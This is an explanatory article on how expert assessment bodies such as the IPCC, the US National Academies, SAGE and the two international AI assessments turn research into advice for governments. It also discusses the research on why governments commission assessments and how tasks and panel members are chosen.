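# Expert assessment bodies: how technical findings are turned into advice that governments use

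## What expert assessment bodies are and how the main ones are set up

An expert assessment body is an organisation or panel through which experts review existing research on a question posed for decision makers, judge as a group what it shows, and report the result to governments. This structured judgement is called an assessment. The best-known body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The US National Academies do similar work across science, engineering and medicine, and committees of outside scientists advise individual ministries and agencies. Since 2023, governments have started two such efforts on artificial intelligence (AI).

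In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the political scientists Clark, Mitchell and Cash define an assessment slightly more broadly, as any formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help people make decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, who issued the result and what it was. The definition allows for new research but excludes technical advice that a decision maker receives in private. By their account, experts completed two or three global assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. By 2003, large assessments were under way on at least a dozen issues.

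An assessment differs from both a raw result and a literature review. Suppose a team of glaciologists measures how fast one Antarctic glacier is losing ice. Their paper is a raw result, a finding as its producer reports it, before any body has assessed it. Someone writing a literature review might include that paper with a hundred others, but the reviewer picks the question, answers to a journal, and may leave conflicting results unresolved. Assessment authors are commissioned to answer a question that officials need settled, and they have to agree among themselves how far the evidence supports their answer.

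Expert assessment differs from both advocacy and regulation. A property developers' association lobbying against new sea walls could cite the same hundred papers as an assessment body, but it would choose them to support a position it already held. The National Academies turn down projects that look like advocacy or have a foregone conclusion. A government that fixes the height of the walls is regulating, which assessment bodies have no power to do. Several of them also avoid recommending a course of action. The IPCC may set out risks and discuss possible responses in its reports, but it does not tell policymakers which to choose (IPCC, 2024). National Academies committees and many government advisory committees do make recommendations.

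### The IPCC

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. The Panel's members are 195 governments, whose delegates meet at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report. They also elect a 34-member Bureau for each assessment cycle, mainly to lead the scientific work.

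Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports, in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III how to limit it. A separate task force maintains the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. According to the IPCC, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's Bureau selects them, considering region, gender and school of thought as well as expertise. A chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment.

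The authors assess published literature and do no new research for the report. They state how sure they are in calibrated language, meaning fixed words for probability or confidence, each tied to a stated range or standard. They control the chapters, but they share control of the summary for policymakers, the short part written for officials, with governments. Governments approve this summary sentence by sentence with the authors present (line-by-line approval). In the IPCC, government delegates do this in working group sessions before the full Panel considers the report.

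The IPCC gets its money from WMO, UNEP, voluntary contributions by member governments, and the UN climate convention, the treaty whose negotiators are among the main users of its reports. It does not pay its authors or Bureau members a salary. It normally publishes a full report every five to seven years, according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate panel fails to agree date for global warming update*.

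### The US National Academies

The National Academies are private institutions, the oldest of which Congress chartered in 1863. A sponsor, often a federal agency, pays for each study and agrees with the Academies on a written statement of task, which sets the question and limits of the work. A committee of volunteers then writes the report. About 6,000 experts volunteer for the Academies' projects each year, and many of them are not elected members.

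Once the committee starts work, the sponsor has little control over the text. All sponsors must agree to any substantive change to the project, but none may receive the report until review is complete. Independent experts, whose names the committee does not know, review the draft. They check whether it answers the statement of task without going beyond it, and whether the evidence supports each finding and recommendation. A volunteer monitor then judges whether the committee has responded adequately to the reviews, and the National Academies' Office of Peer Review gives final approval. Drafts and reviews remain permanently confidential.

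The Academies treat a published report as part of the record. They correct small factual errors soon after release, but they will not revise or withdraw a report even if the science has since changed. A government that wants an updated answer has to find a sponsor for a new study.

### Government advisory committees

An advisory committee is a standing or temporary group of outside experts that advises one government or agency. Most U.S. federal committees fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act requires a written charter, a membership fairly balanced in its points of view, and meetings open to the public unless a listed exemption applies. A federal official must attend each meeting and may adjourn it. The charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it or another law sets a different term. The committee decides what to advise, but the agency does not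 have to follow the advice.

The United Kingdom's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) has no fixed membership. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it when a crisis requires it and invites people to suit the problem, so a flood and an epidemic involve different scientists. It advises the ministers and officials managing the emergency, often within days. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government began publishing SAGE's minutes only in May 2020, about four months after the group first met about the virus. Before then, much of its advice would have failed Clark and his co-authors' requirement that an assessment be publicly available, though the scientists were doing much the same work as in an assessment, reading the evidence together and telling a government what it supported.

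Treaties also have advisory committees. The International Whaling Commission set up its Scientific Committee in 1951, half a century after marine scientists first warned that hunters were taking too many large whales. In *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) compared such committees across six environmental regimes, meaning the rules and procedures that states build around a shared problem. They found that governments have become quicker to organise the science. In the climate and ozone cases, the scientific bodies began at the same time as the political ones or earlier.

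### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is a publication produced by a team, and it was not established by treaty or statute. It originated at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

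A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, under the chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An Expert Advisory Panel gave feedback on the draft, limited to technical matters. Its members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, drawn from the states invited to Bletchley, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to take up, and made no specific policy recommendations. The chair holds ultimate responsibility for the text.

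Companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose systems are part of what the report assesses. Like civil society reviewers, they could comment, but the writers did not have to accept their comments. The secretariat comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

### The UN scientific panel on AI

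The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is the newest of these bodies and has the most elaborate appointment procedure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, created the panel. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep disclosing them. The panel covers non-military AI. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on single themes.

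The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to its *FAQ* on the panel. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres said that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. He then recommended 40 people, 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them as a single list on 12 February 2026. The United States had requested a recorded vote, which was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

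Members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The secretariat must work within existing UN resources, but states, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which the Assembly wants made public. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no UN organ reviews or approves the findings.

In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines, under a rule that one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Bengio therefore leads or helps to lead both of the international assessments of AI, so they are less independent of each other than one would expect of two separate institutions. But the AI Safety Report narrowed its 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, whose remit also includes opportunities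 and social effects.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members were appointed. The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference that began in Geneva five days later. It covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and its main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel plans its next annual report for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate as early as its eighty-second session, which begins in 2027.

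| Body | Who commissions | Who writes | Who can change the text | Who pays | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 195 member governments, by consensus | Volunteer scientists in three working groups | Authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary for policymakers | WMO, UNEP, the UN climate convention, voluntary contributions from governments | Normally five to seven years |
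| US National Academies | A sponsor, often a federal agency | A volunteer committee | The committee, in response to anonymous reviewers | The sponsor | Varies with the task |
| US committees under the 1972 Act | An agency, the president or Congress | Outside members, with agency support | The committee | The federal government | Varies; charters normally last two years |
| SAGE (UK) | The government, in an emergency | Invited scientists and officials | The group, under its chair | The government | Often days |
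| International AI Safety Report | The UK government, after the Bletchley summit | A team of over 30 under a chair | The writers and the chair | The UK AI Security Institute and Mila supply the secretariat | About a year per edition |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly | 40 appointed members | The members | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | One report a year |

Governments have a hand in all six, as commissioners, paymasters or nominators. Only in the IPCC can they hold up a sentence.

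### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Clark, Mitchell, Cash and their colleagues spent five years studying why some assessments change what governments do and others don't. They first expected a report's content, and the links between its authors and its users, to explain most of the difference. After a first round of cases, they concluded that the process around a report (who took part, who argued with whom, who learned what) mattered more than the document, and that getting the science right was only one of three things users looked for.

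An assessment appears to need at least some salience, credibility and legitimacy to have influence, though even all three together do not guarantee it. Users consider an assessment salient if it is relevant to a decision they face, credible if they think it is technically sound, and legitimate if they think it came from a fair process that took account of the concerns of the people affected.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) drew on cases from water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. The later book added others, including a 1985 climate assessment that changed the international debate where earlier ones had not, acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe, sea-level projections in Maine and Hawai‘i, and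 farmers in Zimbabwe deciding whether to use a seasonal rainfall forecast when planting. The researchers chose these detailed case studies for breadth, and said they were exploring propositions, not testing hypotheses. Nearly all the cases concern the environment. The framework is a good guide to what to look for in an assessment body, but a weaker basis for predicting how a given one will fare.

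*Information as Influence* (2002), by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, treats salience, credibility and legitimacy as judgements that audiences make about an assessment, so the same body can satisfy one government but not another. Governments differed in this way when they voted on the 40 names for the UN panel. The developing countries of the Group of 77, together with China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The US delegate objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, as the Inquirer reported, and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected the expert nominated by Russia of a conflict of interest.

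Procedures that raise one of the three can lower another, as in the IPCC's dispute over its timetable. Its seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and governments still have not agreed when the reports should come out. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on this, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The impasse has lasted nearly three years, according to Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (2026).

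Many governments, notably European ones, want all three working group reports in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Reports that arrive after the review would be much less salient to it. Others, including Saudi Arabia, India and China, say that waiting until 2029 would give developing countries more time to absorb the findings. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would leave them unusually little time to write. That schedule would therefore make the reports more salient but somewhat less legitimate, at least to governments that expect to be rushed.

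Not everyone accepts that fairness is the real motive. The French envoy Benoit Faraco blamed "a few countries seeking to slow down the process", and the chair of the Least Developed Countries group, which represents 44 of the world's poorest states, signed a ministers' letter against separating the UN's policy cycle from the science. The gain in salience may also be smaller than it seems. Bomzan lists the four timetables still under consideration and gives June 2028 as the end of the stocktake's technical phase. Under all four, only the Working Group I report would be out by then. Delegates are due to try again online on 1–3 December 2026.

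### Audience models

Salience in particular depends on knowing who the readers are. An audience model is a representation of what readers know, believe and want, and of what they will do with a text. A writer uses it to decide what to put first, what to explain and what to leave out.

An invented finding about the sea level at a city's flood barrier might read like this for a specialist: "Median rise at the gauge by 2070 is 0.42 m relative to 1995–2014 (5–95% range 0.27–0.66 m), with ice-sheet dynamics contributing most of the upper tail." The version for a minister might read: "The barrier can cope with 66 cm of sea-level rise. There is about one chance in twenty that the sea will rise further than that by 2070. Raising the barrier takes fifteen years, so to have it ready by then, the government must decide by 2055."

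The probability is the same in both, but the writer added the height of the barrier, the building time and the deadline to what the specialist wrote, because the minister has a decision to make and will not work out the date from a percentile. An AI without an audience model, a system built to work on scientific or engineering problems without representing the people who will read its output, would have to leave that step to someone else. The National Academies list titles and summaries, which a minister is most likely to read, among the parts of a report that may need extra institutional review.

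## Why governments ask for an assessment instead of acting on raw results

A minister deciding when to raise a flood barrier could act on the newest paper about melting ice, and governments do sometimes act on a single finding, mostly when the decision costs little and nobody objects. Before they sign a treaty or pass a costly regulation, they tend to ask for an assessment, even though it may take years.

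Governments may ask for an assessment for five reasons, though the amount of evidence for each varies widely. Officials can't judge rival experts themselves. A group of experts makes fewer mistakes than one expert. Countries need facts that both sides accept before they can negotiate. Agencies may have to defend a decision in court. Finally, a report that many experts sign spreads the blame if the decision turns out badly.

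### Judging rival experts

Suppose two glaciologists advise the minister, and one expects melting ice to add four times as much to the sea by 2070 as the other does. Both are professors at good universities. The minister can't check either calculation and has no time to learn how. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. He asked whether a layperson who remains a layperson can ever have good grounds for trusting one expert over another, and thought the answer was sometimes yes. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

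- the arguments that each expert makes for her own view and against her rival's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how other experts rate the two, including through degrees and appointments
- any interests or biases that might sway them
- how often each has been right before

The minister can learn little from the arguments themselves, because most of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that someone outside the field can't tell whether they are true. A listener can still notice if one expert rebuts every point while the other never does, and Goldman accepts this as a modest sign of greater expertise. But he warns against reading much into a quick, smooth reply, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give one without knowing more.

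Interests are easier to check, since an official can often find out who paid for a study. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The check fails if everyone in a field has the same bias. For example, researchers who compete for funding may all overstate their evidence to outsiders, and an official who consults more of them will hear the same overstatement again.

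Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown her skill to people who can't follow her methods. But the minister must decide about the barrier by 2055, and nobody can check a forecast of the sea level in 2070 until fifteen years after that.

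By asking for an assessment, the minister hands the comparison to experts, who can judge each other using knowledge of the subject that a novice lacks. A panel of glaciologists could find the assumption that makes the two forecasts differ, and work out whether the evidence favours either value. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* considers it extremely unpromising for laypeople to try to settle the scientific issue themselves, because experts have the advantage of their training.

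The minister still has to decide whether to trust the panel. That is usually easier than choosing between experts, since a panel can publish its procedures and its members' interests, and a permanent panel builds up a track record. But if a rival panel reports the opposite, the minister must again choose between experts.

### What pooling adds

A panel may also be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and fifteen experts each have a 60% chance of picking the right one. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem behind this in 1785. To get the figure, one adds up the chances that exactly eight, nine, and so on up to fifteen of the experts are right:

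$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{15-k} \approx 0.787$$

Experts seldom judge independently, though. They may use the same satellite record, or have learned the same model from the same teacher. Suppose that all fifteen share one opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, and that the shared opinion is right 60% of the time, like any single expert's. The majority is then right about 69% of the time (0.5 × 78.7% + 0.5 × 60%), which is only half the panel's original advantage over one expert.

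| Number of experts, each right 60% of the time | Majority right if all judge independently | Majority right if they share one opinion half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 15 | 79% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Adding people doesn't fix this. If experts share the same opinion half the time, even an unlimited number of them would be right only 80% of the time, barely more often than fifteen independent experts. A body of fifteen would therefore gain more from finding people who use different data and methods than from doubling in size. Pooling also helps only if the experts do better than chance. If each were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the whole field had learned the same mistaken theory, a majority of fifteen would be right at most 40% of the time, and only 21% of the time if their errors were independent.

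In this example, a unanimous panel is less likely to be right than a split one. Fifteen independent experts who are each right 60% of the time would all be right on only about one question in 2,100. If the whole panel agrees, its members almost certainly share one opinion, so they are right only 60% of the time. When the panel splits, its majority is right 79% of the time. Real experts can be far more accurate than 60%, and then they would be expected to agree even if they were independent. Fifteen independent experts who are each right 99% of the time would all be right on 86% of questions. An official who sees a unanimous report therefore needs to know how the experts came to agree.

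Goldman makes a similar point about adding one expert at a time. Let H be some claim about the ice, and let X and Y stand for the events that two experts believe it. The strength of their joint testimony is a ratio, which says how much more likely they both are to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

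The last fraction measures how much the second expert's agreement adds. Agreement from an independent expert who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the minister started at even odds, the first expert's agreement raises the chance that the claim is true to 60%, and the second's raises it to 69%. But someone who believes whatever the first expert believes would agree whether or not the claim were true, so the last fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 60%, however many such followers agree.

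A second expert's agreement can count as further evidence even if she is not fully independent of the first. Goldman requires only that she would be more likely to agree if her colleague were right than if he were wrong. She could meet that standard by running a separate experiment or by checking his reasons carefully for flaws. Panel discussion can therefore help if members test each other's reasons, but it can do harm if they defer to the most eminent member or keep their disagreement to themselves.

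In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is when many competent people compare several leading scientists and choose to follow the same one, since their choice is some evidence in that scientist's favour. Goldman's warning still applies to an official who counts papers, because ten papers that reanalyse one dataset look like ten separate results until someone traces them back to it. Assessment authors can do this, although they might not.

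### Agreed facts for negotiators, courts and ministers

Two countries that share a fish stock each have a motive to produce an estimate that lets their own boats catch more, so neither is likely to accept the other's figure. Clark and colleagues describe a tradition in the study of international relations that expects this, because governments assume that other governments release information to gain an advantage. States could rely on their own scientists for shared problems, but most see advantages in pooling expertise and data. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, for example, supplies expertise to several fishing agreements without formal ties to them.

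A joint assessment can help negotiators even if it is no more accurate than the best national study, because once they accept one estimate of the stock, they can move on to how to divide it. Sceptics reply that powerful states can use a joint assessment to manipulate weaker ones too. Clark and colleagues suggest that governments may be more receptive when they recognise how much their own country's welfare depends on what others do. Both views are hard to test, since nobody can rerun a negotiation without its assessment. But the IPCC's members fought for a long time over when its reports should come out, which suggests they thought the reports affected the climate talks.

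Judges face the novice's problem too, and US courts have partly answered it by asking what other experts think. Goldman notes that under the governing test from 1923 to 1993, courts admitted scientific testimony only if the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced this test with four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient. They still include general acceptance, and also whether the evidence has been peer reviewed and published.

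Those rules decide which testimony a court will hear, and courts review government agencies under different rules. But an agency that expects a lawsuit has a similar reason to show that it relied on more than one scientist's view. The US Environmental Protection Agency did this in 2009, when it used existing assessments to find that greenhouse gases endanger public health. This reason should matter most where courts often overturn agency decisions. It explains much less about a body such as the IPCC, which mainly informs negotiators.

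Ministers may also ask for an assessment to spread the blame. If a decision turns out badly, a minister who followed a report by fifty scientists is in a better position than one who followed a single adviser. This motive is hard to prove, because a minister who only wanted the right answer would ask for the same report. It might show later, since a minister looking for cover would attribute even choices the experts never made to them. In early 2020, British ministers said they were following the science on Covid-19 while the minutes of their scientific advisory group, SAGE, were still unpublished, so the public couldn't compare the policy with the advice. The political scientist Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls people who hide their advocacy behind science "stealth issue advocates", and includes politicians as well as experts. Some politicians do use advice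 this way, but that doesn't show how often they ask for it for this reason.

### When officials do act on single findings

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments in Brazil, run with a national association of municipal governments, that tested whether officials can use raw results. If they could not, giving them a result should have changed nothing.

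In one experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered them the results of randomly chosen studies, one at a time, revealing only each study's location and sample size beforehand. Officials could buy a result with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs at all. On average, they did not favour results that confirmed what they already believed.

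Officials were less good at weighing one study against another. They gave larger studies more weight, but apparently not enough. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under the researchers' assumptions, someone following the rules of probability would have given the Colombian study 10.9 times the weight, relative to their prior belief, but the officials gave it 1.8 times the weight. For a national US study and a small one from Michigan, the ratio should have been 37.9 but was 5.4. The researchers can't tell whether officials trusted the small studies too much or the large ones too little. Either way, officials who took raw results one by one would have reached a different conclusion than a panel that weighted them properly.

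The other experiment measured what municipalities did. At a convention in late 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents reported using such reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised the likelihood of using them by 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

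The mayors, though, received something closer to a very small assessment than a raw result. An instructor presented six studies, selected by the researchers, in plain language at an event run by an organisation the mayors trusted, and handed out a printed brief. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a bare recommendation, without evidence, would have worked as well.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments redesign letters and emails. A trial might test whether a simpler letter got more people to pay a traffic fine. After each trial, the city received a short non-technical report and a presentation. Cities went on to use a tested version after only 27% of the trials.

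The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes with a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those with no effect or a negative one. In a survey that DellaVigna and colleagues ran beforehand, researchers and practitioners had predicted a much wider gap, 47% against 11%. There were too few trials to rule out a true gap of twenty points. Whether the city already sent the letter or email mattered much more. When the trial had modified an existing one, the city adopted the change 67% of the time (14 of 21 trials). When the trial had created a new one, the city adopted it 12% of the time (6 of 52).

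DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, but with a new letter, someone has to decide each time to send it. Of the 15 staff who said they remembered a result, 14 had it right, so forgetting wasn't the problem. City employees who were asked what would help them adopt successful changes rated priority from their leaders highly and stronger evidence among the least helpful. If the cities had adopted every change that worked, the targeted outcomes would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the actual gain was about 0.9 points.

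The decisions in both countries were local, cheap and easy to reverse. The Brazilian researchers chose reminder letters partly because they were inexpensive and not obviously politically sensitive. The US cities had cleared legal and political hurdles before each trial began. Early childhood programmes cost far more, but there the researchers measured only beliefs and interest, within minutes. No mayor had to choose between experts who disagreed, or persuade a rival government to accept the figures. The experiments therefore show officials acting on research in cases where they have least reason to ask for an assessment. The US results also suggest that asking for an assessment could help governments use findings. A government that has requested a report and must respond by a set date already has a process in which to use the findings, much like a city that already sends a letter, though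 neither study tested this idea.

### Disputes that more science prolongs

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that agreeing on the facts often doesn't help people decide, contrary to the assumption made so far. Governments have paid for large bodies of research to settle disputes over climate change, nuclear waste and endangered species, but he thinks the disputes have often become more bitter as the research has grown.

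Sarewitz argues that nature is complicated enough for honest researchers in different disciplines to produce sound facts that support different policies. Climate change, for example, is a problem of energy, farming, public health, biodiversity and economic development. Each of these perspectives has its own experts and suits some interests better than others, so each side in a dispute can find respectable facts to support its position. Sarewitz thinks that what people call scientific uncertainty is often a mismatch between these bodies of knowledge, and that more research may make the mismatch worse.

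Sarewitz's main example is the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to Florida. The official margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. He imagines handing the count to neutral experts. Statisticians would model the error rates of the voting machines, psychologists would study confusing ballots, and engineers would test how the punch cards tore. Before any of them could produce a total, someone would have to decide whether to count what voters intended or only what they had marked, and each side would know which choice favored its candidate. The Miami Herald later sponsored a recount and found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts had settled the election in 36 days, and most Americans accepted the result because they accepted the rules.

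If this is right, asking for an assessment may be a mistake whenever people disagree about values. It can delay the decision by years, give each side more to cite, and let politicians discuss scientific uncertainty when they should be discussing who pays. Sarewitz wants them to settle disputes over values openly, through politics, before they turn to science. People's views on whether the science is good enough seem to follow their politics. He notes that US conservatives were the keenest to say it was good enough to support the planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, while liberals were the keenest to say it was good enough to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

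The Florida example is less like an environmental dispute than it seems, because the Supreme Court's ruling made Bush president whatever the true count had been. A court ruling can't change how high the sea will rise, so a government that has fully settled its values may still build the barrier too low. International disputes also lack a court whose decision everyone will accept, so they often can't be settled quickly by political means, as the Florida dispute was.

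Sarewitz's argument also counts more against funding extra research than against assessing what exists. *Science, Politics, and U.S. Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, distinguishes researchers, who search relentlessly for alternative explanations, from advisers, who often look for a consensus judgement before the knowledge is complete. If uncertainty comes partly from disciplines that don't fit together, it makes sense to have their members meet and explain why. An assessment that governments have agreed to commission, under rules they accept, also gets some of its authority in the same way as the court did. But it will not settle who should pay, and where that is the whole dispute, Sarewitz is right that governments should not wait for it.

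### The honest broker

Pielke makes a related objection to how scientists advise. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he describes four roles an expert can take, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A pure scientist explains what makes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers whatever questions the visitor asks, like a hotel concierge. An issue advocate recommends a favourite restaurant. An honest broker gives the visitor information about all the restaurants in town and lets them choose.

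To show when facts can settle a matter, Pielke imagines fifty people in an auditorium. If a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so they need to know where it is and how fast it is moving. If they are deciding whether to allow abortion in their community, no new information will make them agree. Scientists who treat the abortion debate like the tornado encourage everyone to present their politics as science. They also tend to narrow the choices to the one they prefer. Pielke thinks climate scientists did this when they backed the Kyoto Protocol, although the science would have supported many other policies. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he also accuses the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy for slipping assumptions into its analysis.

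This is a serious charge against any body that works by consensus, because fifteen experts who must agree on one text have good reason to drop the options that divide them. A government that reads only the agreed text may never learn that those options existed. Pielke doesn't think every debate needs an honest broker, because advocacy groups together sometimes cover the whole range of choices. He thinks brokers are most useful when politics is gridlocked or the subject needs highly specialised knowledge, which is also when governments are likely to ask for an assessment.

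In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, Jasanoff (2008) reviewed Pielke's book for American Scientist and thought its division of questions into "tornadoes" and "abortions" was too simple. What people learn can move a question from one category to the other. As they have learned more about the climate, for example, they have come to treat burning carbon less as a private matter and more as conduct that harms others. An adviser who sorted the questions at the start would miss this change.

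She also argues that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on research on human embryos, a subject on which people held irreconcilable views. It proposed allowing experiments under state regulation on embryos up to fourteen days old and banning them after that. No fact about embryos required that exact number, but it gave politicians a line they could defend. The case shows that an agreed recommendation can help even when the disagreement is moral, though one success doesn't show that expert consensus usually calms disputes over values, and a longer list of options might have done no harm.

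Jasanoff agrees with Pielke more than the tone of her review suggests. She too thinks that scientists often build values into their methods without noticing, and she wants advisers to be open about the limits of what they know. But she sees great value in expert committees that examine the facts together, provided that their membership passes democratic tests of balance and fair representation. A flood barrier panel of fifteen ice-sheet modellers would fail those tests if nobody on it knew about the people living behind the barrier.

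## Setting the question and choosing the experts

Before experts can advise a minister on a flood barrier, someone has to write the question and choose the experts. Both choices get little attention, and either can rule out findings the evidence would have supported.

### The wording of the task

At the National Academies, staff and board members negotiate with the sponsor over the study's cost, its length and the statement of task, which sets out the question. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, the executive committee of a governing board must then approve the statement, and often changes it first. The sponsor has no control over the study after that, so an agency that wants a particular answer has its best chance of getting it before the wording is settled. The wording also affects who serves on the committee, because staff use it to work out what expertise and perspectives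 are needed.

If the minister in the invented flood barrier example asks, "What is the most likely rise in sea level at the barrier by 2070?", the committee answers 42 cm, and she can announce that the barrier is high enough because it can cope with 66 cm. If she instead asks how likely the sea is to overwhelm the barrier, and how long she can wait before raising it, the same experts with the same papers report a one-in-twenty chance and a deadline of 2055. They would not report under either task that moving people uphill might cost less than raising the barrier. A committee that included this point could expect trouble at review, since the Academies' reviewers check that a report stays within its task.

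The IPCC's member governments decide which questions its reports address. They and observer organisations nominate experts for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline of chapters and topics. The governments, meeting as the Panel, then amend and approve the outline by consensus before the Bureau picks the authors. A government can therefore refuse to accept a heading years before it sees a draft. Because the outline lists only topics, the authors can still report whatever the evidence supports under each heading, but they may struggle to find room for a subject that has no heading.

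The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. It excludes a program that only matches faces, even if police use the program to arrest the wrong person. The report also sets out evidence without recommending policies, so its writers can say that a safeguard often fails but not that governments should require a better one. This probably makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to support the same report, but it leaves officials to work out what to do about a failing safeguard.

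### Choosing the members

The Academies' staff ask widely for nominations and draw up a slate. After several internal reviews, the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional committee, and the Academies publish the list for comment. The members fill in disclosure forms and, at their first meeting, privately discuss one another's interests and the balance of the group. The Academies look into any problems and change the membership if they need to before giving final approval.

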